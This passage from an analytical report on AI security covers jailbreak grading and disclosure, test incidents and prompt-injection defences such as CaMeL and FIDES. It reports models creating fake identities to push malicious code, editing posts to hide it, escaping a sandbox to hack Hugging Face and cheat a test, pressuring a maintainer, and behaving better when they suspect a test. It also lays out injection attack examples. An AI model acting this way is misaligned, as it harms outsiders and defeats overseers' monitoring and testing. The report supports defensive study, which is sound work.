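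Moussouris also argues that attackers will use foreign or open-weight models instead, which she expects to match Mythos within months. This is a strong objection to blocking abilities those models already have, but a weaker one to blocking abilities only Mythos has. Even a few months' delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers can find them as easily. The value of a block depends on what attackers could do without the model, and Anthropic proposes to grade jailbreaks by the same standard.

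### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The grades run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
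|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can get the same result with existing tools | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

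Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponisation is about skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. The scores are added to give a grade, unless capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic explains this exception using Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, it would have received a high grade because it would have made the attacker much more dangerous. The same jailbreak would get a grade of zero today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

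By this standard, Amazon's finding would presumably be CJS-0, provided Anthropic's tests of the other models are right. The scale suits Anthropic, whose product had just returned from a recall, because it would give the cause of that recall a score of zero. But the principle has independent support. A few days before Anthropic outlined its proposal, CNAS suggested four axes, one of which also gives little weight to capabilities that are already available. Another, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, although it matters a lot for agents.

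Measuring a jailbreak's harm against existing tools can understate the overall danger, because the tools keep improving. Suppose five companies each release a model that can find flaws no tool could find a year earlier, and attackers can already get this help from four of them. A jailbreak of the fifth model adds little, so it gets a low grade. Yet attackers can do much more than they could a year ago, and each company can truthfully say that the other models offer the same help. The official who spoke to Axios had a fixed level in mind instead, with any model as capable as Mythos needing scrutiny. A fixed level doesn't shift as tools improve, but it would keep restricting a capability long after everyone had it. A government probably needs both measures, the first to decide how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak and the second to track what attackers can do overall.

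The draft limits how far a company can downplay a finding. Anthropic can raise a grade above what the scores imply, for example because no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. However, the company still chooses the scores.

Resilient Cyber compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations used CVSS scores for years to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach the affected system. The US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on them. Resilient Cyber predicts a similar problem with CJS, because it doesn't account for what the model can do in a particular product.

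This criticism is right, and a company shouldn't take a low CJS grade as evidence that its product is safe. The grade measures help with hacking, and a user who talks a company's assistant into issuing refunds may not need to hack anything. The author would also prefer that an independent standards body own the scale, rather than the companies whose models it grades.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programme as much more open than usual. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. But Anthropic doesn't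 pay researchers for their reports, although it has written that some people may sell jailbreaks to criminals if there are no well-paid ways to report them.

For jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI require researchers to apply and to sign agreements that forbid them from discussing their findings without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that cybersecurity got the more open programme because of pressure after the recall, since the risks don't explain the difference. Other companies offer less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

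Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but don't want developers to grade reports about their own models, because a developer has an incentive to call every jailbreak minor. They propose an independent organisation that would grade reports, alert all affected companies and give them a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher publishes. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. CNAS proposes giving a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before anyone decided on a response.

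Either arrangement would have helped in June. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. A neutral tester could probably have checked this in a few days. Instead, the finding reached the government through a call between Amazon's chief executive and the treasury secretary.

### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has already delayed some launches. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training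 the company's next model. Anthropic wants that time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. In June Anthropic argued that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough despite the jailbreak. By November it had decided that its classifiers weren't good enough for the models coming next. These positions are consistent, because a classifier can be good enough for one model but not for a more capable one. In the invented example above, one malicious request in 100 gets through. If the model can only find flaws that any scanner would find, that request does little harm, but if the model can do what only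 a few experts in the world can do, a single request may do unacceptable harm.

The pause is fairly strong evidence that training plus safeguards is not enough to make the most capable models safe when anyone can use them. Companies rarely hold back products to make this point, and Anthropic gives up sales while it waits. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though, so investors don't seem to have minded. The evidence doesn't extend to less capable models or to a version restricted to approved organisations. Amodei doesn't say in that passage what standard the classifiers have to meet, so customers can't tell how far short the classifiers fell. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has given employee-like access, such as METR, are better placed to find out.

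## Harmful actions by models that nobody attacked

Better classifiers help against people who misuse a model, but a model can also do harm while working for someone who means well. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody had hijacked the model or told it to attack the project. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking and given the model internet access, so the test is better evidence about the model's training than about any product on sale.

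### The July 2026 test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of hacking ability in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, the agent took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

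The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. When someone publicly questioned the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left instructions meant to hijack other people's AI coding tools.

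The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour, but the first of these actions had happened on 25 July.

The rate of nine runs in 43, about 21%, probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself, because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

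AISI accepts part of the blame. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. But the faulty prompt doesn't explain every attack, since in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still attacked outsiders.

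Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and some similar ones to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards.

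### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by restarting the task just before the model submitted the malicious code. They simulated the internet this time, so the model's actions could not reach anyone.

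On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. They note that a company would normally put such a restriction in the developer's or user's instructions, where it might work better.

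The model could give the right answer and then act against it, so lack of information is a poor explanation for its actions. This matters to anyone buying an agent, because many safety tests check a single reply to a question or request. A model can do well on those tests and behave differently 100 steps into a difficult task.

Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

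Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which is common among real programmers. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found in any model favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They have only indirect evidence for this because they don't know how the companies trained the models.

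Such reasoning also weakens monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. If the reasoning describes a harmful action as harmless, a monitor may not flag the action. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents for this reason.

### Eight models in 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, again with classifiers off. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the model could reach simulated people who were not part of the task. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to one of these people.

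| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
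| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The researchers built every scenario to make an attack on outsiders tempting, so these results don't estimate how often the models do this in ordinary work. The comparison between models is more useful. Mythos 5 was much worse than the rest, but it wasn't the only model to attack outsiders.

GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. OpenAI's next two models did attack more often, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this pattern from tests run before Astra's public release. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since the model ran out of room for more text in 153 of its 200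 runs.

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1, released less than three months later, tried to deliver malicious code in about one run in 300. The improvement could be due to successful training, but there is another possible explanation.

### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Models that suspect a test generally don't attack, so the newer ones may have behaved well because they recognised it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute it to training.

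Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $q$ of test runs. It misbehaves at rate $a$ when it suspects one and at rate $b$ when it doesn't. The test then measures

$$m=qa+(1-q)b$$

As an invented example, if $q$ is 90%, $a$ is zero and the measured rate $m$ is 1%, then $b$ is 10%. In real work, where the model rarely suspects a test, it would misbehave about ten times as often as it did in the test. A tester who sees only the 1% can't distinguish this case from one where $a$ and $b$ are equal and test awareness makes no difference.

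Excluding the runs in which the model mentions a test helps if the model writes down its suspicions, but the model may not do so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, though it had mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question may have given it the idea, so the share of runs in which it suspected a test could be anywhere between 2% and 45%.

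A related suspicion can make a model look worse than it is. If a model thinks its tools are returning invented results, it may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated this suspicion in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still treat such attacks as important evidence, because models also mistake real settings for simulations. Mythos 5 made this mistake in July about a real maintainer. They also cite OpenAI's finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, which was real work. An agent that feels free to break rules whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake is dangerous if it is bad at telling whether they are.

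Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". A buyer should probably treat the newer models' results as encouraging, but not as a measurement of how the models will behave in real use.

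### Incidents outside AISI

Another test also reached real systems. On 21 July, a week before AISI raised its alarm, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes how the models escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. No human directed the intrusion. AISI's agents, by contrast, already had internet access and didn't try to escape their isolated environment. The OpenAI incident is therefore stronger evidence that a capable model can get past technical restrictions as well as ignore unstated ones.

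Anthropic found four further incidents in tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. That makes its conduct easier to excuse than in AISI's test, where nobody had told Mythos 5 that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic then searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million matches and found no other cases as severe. This is useful evidence that such incidents are rare, although Claude might accept the same bad justifications that other monitors do.

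All of these models had tasks that required hacking. There is less evidence from other kinds of work, and most of it is less dramatic. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This happened outside any test, and it resembles the pressure that Mythos 5 put on a maintainer in July.

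Smaller oversteps also occur when nobody is attacking, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions and Fable 5.1's workarounds for broken permission checks, both mentioned earlier. If a company's agents produced a million outputs a month and overstepped at Fable 5.1's rate of under 0.01%, the company could expect up to 100 cases a month. Most might be trivial, but agents that can repair a broken build can also delete the wrong files. Models have less reason to suspect a test when they are monitored during real work, but this method only counts the oversteps that the monitor catches.

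### Why resisting attackers isn't enough

A model can be hard to hijack and still exceed its permissions. GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injections far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in AISI's simulations it tried to attack outsiders more than four times as often. Anthropic reported when it released Mythos 5 that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but Mythos 5 did worst of the eight models in AISI's simulations.

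This isn't very surprising, because training against injections teaches a model to ignore an outsider's text and finish the user's task. In July, Mythos 5 was working on its assigned task, and there was no hostile instruction for it to reject or for an injection scan to find. It had to judge which ways of finishing the task its operator would not want, even though the operator hadn't listed them. Opus 5.5 did well on both kinds of test, so a model can apparently both resist injections and make this judgment, subject to the reservation about test awareness.

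Buyers therefore need separate evidence that an agent stays within its permissions, because even a low rate of successful prompt injections doesn't establish that. The most useful tests would give the agent long tasks from the buyer's own business, including some it can't complete with the access it has, and record what it does when it gets stuck.

### How far the results carry to products

AISI says that the versions it tested aren't commercially available in that configuration, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The task also matters, because attacking a real person is a smaller change in behaviour for an agent that has spent hours trying to break into a simulated network than for one that has been sorting invoices. Järviniemi and colleagues also say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond hacking challenges.

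But some of the test conditions also occur in products. Coding agents often have internet access and work for hours from summaries of their own progress. Members of Project Glasswing also get Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Their defensive security work is fairly close to what AISI was testing.

In public use, Fable 5's classifiers might well have blocked the July attack, since its later steps looked like ordinary hacking. AISI's results therefore support the view that training alone is not enough, but they are weak evidence about training plus safeguards. A classifier that detects hacking would also do little to prevent harm that doesn't look like a cyberattack. Suppose an employee tells the email assistant to get a late refund from a supplier by Friday. After two polite messages fail, the assistant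 might falsely write that the company's lawyers are preparing a claim.

Limits on access protect against a model that oversteps on its own as well as one that an attacker has hijacked. A coding agent with write access to only one project can't damage another, as long as the restriction holds. In July, the last barrier was a maintainer who read the code carefully. AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while the agent is still running. Companies could do the same for their own agents.

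## CaMeL and other designs that assume a hijacked model

A company can also assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and design its product to limit what a fooled model can do. The product doesn't have to detect attacks, but the limits also prevent the model from doing some things its user wants.

### Removing one of three abilities

The simplest limit is to keep any one agent from having all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" that EchoLeak illustrated: access to private data, exposure to outsiders' text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) gave this warning in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, mainly for users who connect tools from different companies. A vendor can close a leak in its own product, usually by blocking the way out, but no vendor can protect a combination that the user put together. Blocking every way out is also hard, since even loading an image can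 leak data, as in EchoLeak.

Meta turned the warning into a rule for developers. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input from people the developer doesn't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three also needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's warning because it covers changes as well as leaks, and an attacker can do damage without stealing anything, for example by getting an agent to delete files.

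Meta's main example is an email assistant with all three properties. To satisfy the rule, the developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders. Alternatively, the developer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft before it is sent. Blocking access to private data would also work, but the assistant needs that access to read the user's email. A buyer can check a product against the rule from a list of its tools, without knowing any attack success rate. Meta concedes that people may approve actions without reading them, and that the rule is awkward for agents that work in the background. The rule also doesn't prevent less serious harm, such as a false statement in a summary.

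### How CaMeL handles one request

CaMeL lets an assistant keep all three properties but controls which data can reach which action. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) goes through the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

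A planning model reads this request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

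1. It fetches the notes and attaches labels that record where they came from and who may read them. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
2. It gives the notes to a second model, the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model can only return an answer, and the program can require that answer to have the form of an email address.
3. It passes the labels on. The name and the address came from the notes, so they are no more trustworthy than the notes.
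4. It checks a policy before every action. For example, a policy might allow an email only to recipients the user already trusts, and otherwise ask the user.

Suppose someone else at the meeting adds a line to the shared notes telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this line also controls the email tool. In CaMeL, the line may hijack the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the planning model has already written the program.

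A cleverer attacker would replace Bob's address with their own, and the program would run as written and send them the document. Willison's two-model design from April 2023, on which CaMeL builds, had this weakness. CaMeL's policy check stops the email because the address came from the notes and isn't one the user trusts. *SPA* (2026), which extends this kind of design to agents that keep working across several requests, points out that such an attack needs no hostile instruction, since a false bank account number in a file is enough. Training a model to ignore outsiders' instructions would therefore not stop it.

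### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for the guarantee. First, the agent's actions must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text may affect which branch of the plan the program takes, but can't add a new one. Second, the interpreter must enforce the policy on every action. If both conditions hold, no wording of an email can make the assistant take an action that the plan doesn't contain or the policy forbids. A parameterised query gives a database similar protection.

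The guarantee leaves several kinds of harm open:

- **False content.** If the user asks for a summary of the notes, whoever edited the notes can make the summary wrong. An attacker can also change the body of an email that the plan allows.
- **A wrong branch.** If the plan is to pay an invoice once the supplier confirms delivery, a false confirmation gets the invoice paid.
- **A loose policy.** A rule about trusted recipients won't stop altered notes from making the assistant send Bob the wrong file. The policy would also have to check whether Bob may read it.
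- **Hostile text in the plan's sources.** The planning model trusts whatever the user pastes into the request, and it also reads the descriptions of any tools the user has added.

Someone also has to write and update the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues call a burden on users. They also warn that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a way to verify CaMeL's policies before a program runs, though a verified policy can still be wrong.

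Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a criticism that CaMeL's labels can miss information that passes through a condition. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the notes mention a merger. If they don't mention one, the variable can keep its trusted label even though its value now depends on the notes. The fault is in the interpreter, which is ordinary software, so programmers should be able to repair it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a way to look for such leaks by mathematical proof. Under its definition, an agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing about the user's data that a reference agent wouldn't reveal anyway.

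CaMeL isn't a defence against jailbreaks, because the planning model takes its instructions directly from the user.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks involving simulated email, Slack, banking and travel, with injections planted in the material the agent reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare results for agents that use GPT-4o:

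| | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

The CaMeL figures are those published by its developers, so the two rows may come from slightly different set-ups. Without an attack, CaMeL completes about a third fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Under attack, it completes slightly more, because the attacks divert the undefended agent from its tasks. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which roughly triples the cost of running the model.

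Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a filter that uses a model to remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. Like CaMeL, the filter stopped every attack, and the agent completed more tasks than with CaMeL (74.1%). But the filter's result is less reliable than CaMeL's because it depends on the attacks in the benchmark, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves consider weak.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the benchmark's fixed attacks with an adaptive attacker that revised each injection over six rounds. On a small OpenAI model, this raised the attack success rate against one filter from 0% to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues add that designs like CaMeL resist reworded attacks only if their policies are correct.

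The drop in completed tasks under CaMeL varies a lot between tests. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which is looser and lets the model choose each step, completed 59 and let four attacks through.

CaMeL's performance also depends on the quality of the planning model. *CapLite* (2026) describes a task on which CaMeL called a very small model 30 times without carrying out any action. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

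Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how much a hijack costs. In the earlier example, an email assistant was worth $200,000 a month to a company that could expect 20 hijacks in that time. If the assistant's value fell in proportion to GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo, CaMeL would cost the company about $71,000 a month in lost work. Assuming that CaMeL prevented every hijack, and ignoring the cost of extra computing, it would be worth using if the average hijack cost more than about $3,500. A company that could lose confidential contracts should probably use it, but it isn't worth it for one that would lose only an occasional draft.

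CaMeL is also the best evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that no design using a current model is safe enough. An attacker can completely control the model that reads the mail and still be unable to send a document to a stranger, and the assistant remains useful for many tasks. But this protection depends on keeping the planning model out of the attacker's reach. It also covers only harm that a policy can describe, and nobody can write a policy that detects a subtly false summary.

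### Several agents working together

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents give each other work, even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asks one agent to look up job applicants in a database and another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans, but the coordinator's message to the Slack agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The Slack agent treats such messages as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to the attacker.

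The outside text had lost its label. A policy that trusts addresses the user has typed might have let the email through, because the attacker's address now appeared to be one of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the fix on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and in none with the fix. Without CaMeL, results varied widely between models, with attacks succeeding 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. Companies increasingly build products from several agents, so a buyer should ask whether a product keeps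 the labels when one agent passes work to another.

### Simpler patterns

Many products don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs, including CaMeL's. All six share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

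| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside | Change the content of an email, but not add another one |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
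| Two models | A planning model handles untrusted text only by reference, and a model without tools reads it | Change a value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The planning model writes a program and an interpreter tracks the data | Change content that the policy allows |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence which information the system looks up |

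The map-reduce pattern suits the recruiter's tool from the start of this report. If a separate model reads each CV and returns only a score, a candidate can still raise their own score by hiding text in their CV, but that text can't lower anyone else's score or make the tool email the other CVs to the candidate. The recruiter would have to read the top few CVs, which a careful recruiter does anyway.

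These patterns work only if the permitted answers are narrow enough. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions whose names have at most 30 characters. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a post about their paper, Willison (2025) wonders whether an attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a 30-character name. If the model could answer only yes or no, an attacker could not include such a suggestion.

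### Microsoft's version

In May 2026 Microsoft added a related design, FIDES, to its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that every piece of content carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for how confidential it is. FIDES lets the model choose each step as it goes, whereas CaMeL requires a complete plan in advance. The software checks the labels before each step happens.

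Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker files a report that tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. Even if the agent obeys and reads the file, the session now contains private data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a quarantined model summarise it.

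The feature is still experimental. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public by default, so one omission can remove the protection without anyone noticing. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default.

Labels can also prevent mistakes when nobody is attacking. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about sales. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

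$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}$$

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, he would be in both sets and the agent could reply on its own. Microsoft argues that this makes approval requests rarer, because the agent asks only when information would reach somebody new. Rarer requests should also get more attention. GitHub's command-line coding assistant has an experimental version of this design, though it doesn't yet cover every tool.

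### Open-ended tasks

The main objection to designs like CaMeL is that people buy agents for work they can't plan in advance. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that these designs "sacrifice the flexibility that makes LLM agents useful in practice". A programmer's agent, for instance, may find out which file to change only after reading an error message and searching for its cause. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures in their tests occurred because it fixed its plan before reading the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this objection. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees, and they recommend building more limited agents.

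One reply is that work is often more predictable than it looks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen, where each step seems to depend on the result of the last. Their planning model writes a long program in advance, with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice. Of 109 tasks that the undefended agent could do, this design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28.4% in one try and 56.9% within five. Achieving the higher figure in practice requires somebody to pick out the successful try, which doesn't help if a failed one has already sent an email.

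The guarantee is also weaker when an agent works by clicking on a screen. CaMeL can apply a policy to "send this email to Bob", but a click at a given position might log in, delete a file or open a hostile website. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing such notices. The extra checks they tried didn't reliably prevent this. CaMeL would therefore protect a browser agent like Atlas much less than an assistant with a separate, clearly defined tool for each action.

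In FIDES, by contrast, the model can change course after reading something. But once untrusted text enters the session, FIDES treats everything after it as untrusted unless the developer removes the text. An agent that reads the web all day would soon need approval for most actions that matter.

Neither reply works when the user lets outside text decide what to do. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Without a defence, attacks on such requests succeeded 87.5% of the time on the small OpenAI model, compared with 43% to 64% for more specific requests. Several defences stayed safe on these requests largely because they limited the agent to read-only tools, which would leave it unable to complete most to-do lists.

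A request to do what Anna asks is the same kind of task. The assistant could have a quarantined model extract what Anna wants, show it to the user and start planning once the user agrees, so that the plan again rests on the user's decision. One click per request is reasonable for an email assistant that gets a few such requests a day, but it would be unworkable for a coding agent that reads hundreds of files an hour. For that agent, it is usually better to apply Meta's rule by letting it read anything while running it on a machine that holds no passwords or private data.

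## What security agencies and lawmakers require before deployment

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises builders to plan for an attacker fooling the model. David C wrote on the NCSC blog on 8 December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so builders should limit the damage it can do and reconsider using a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

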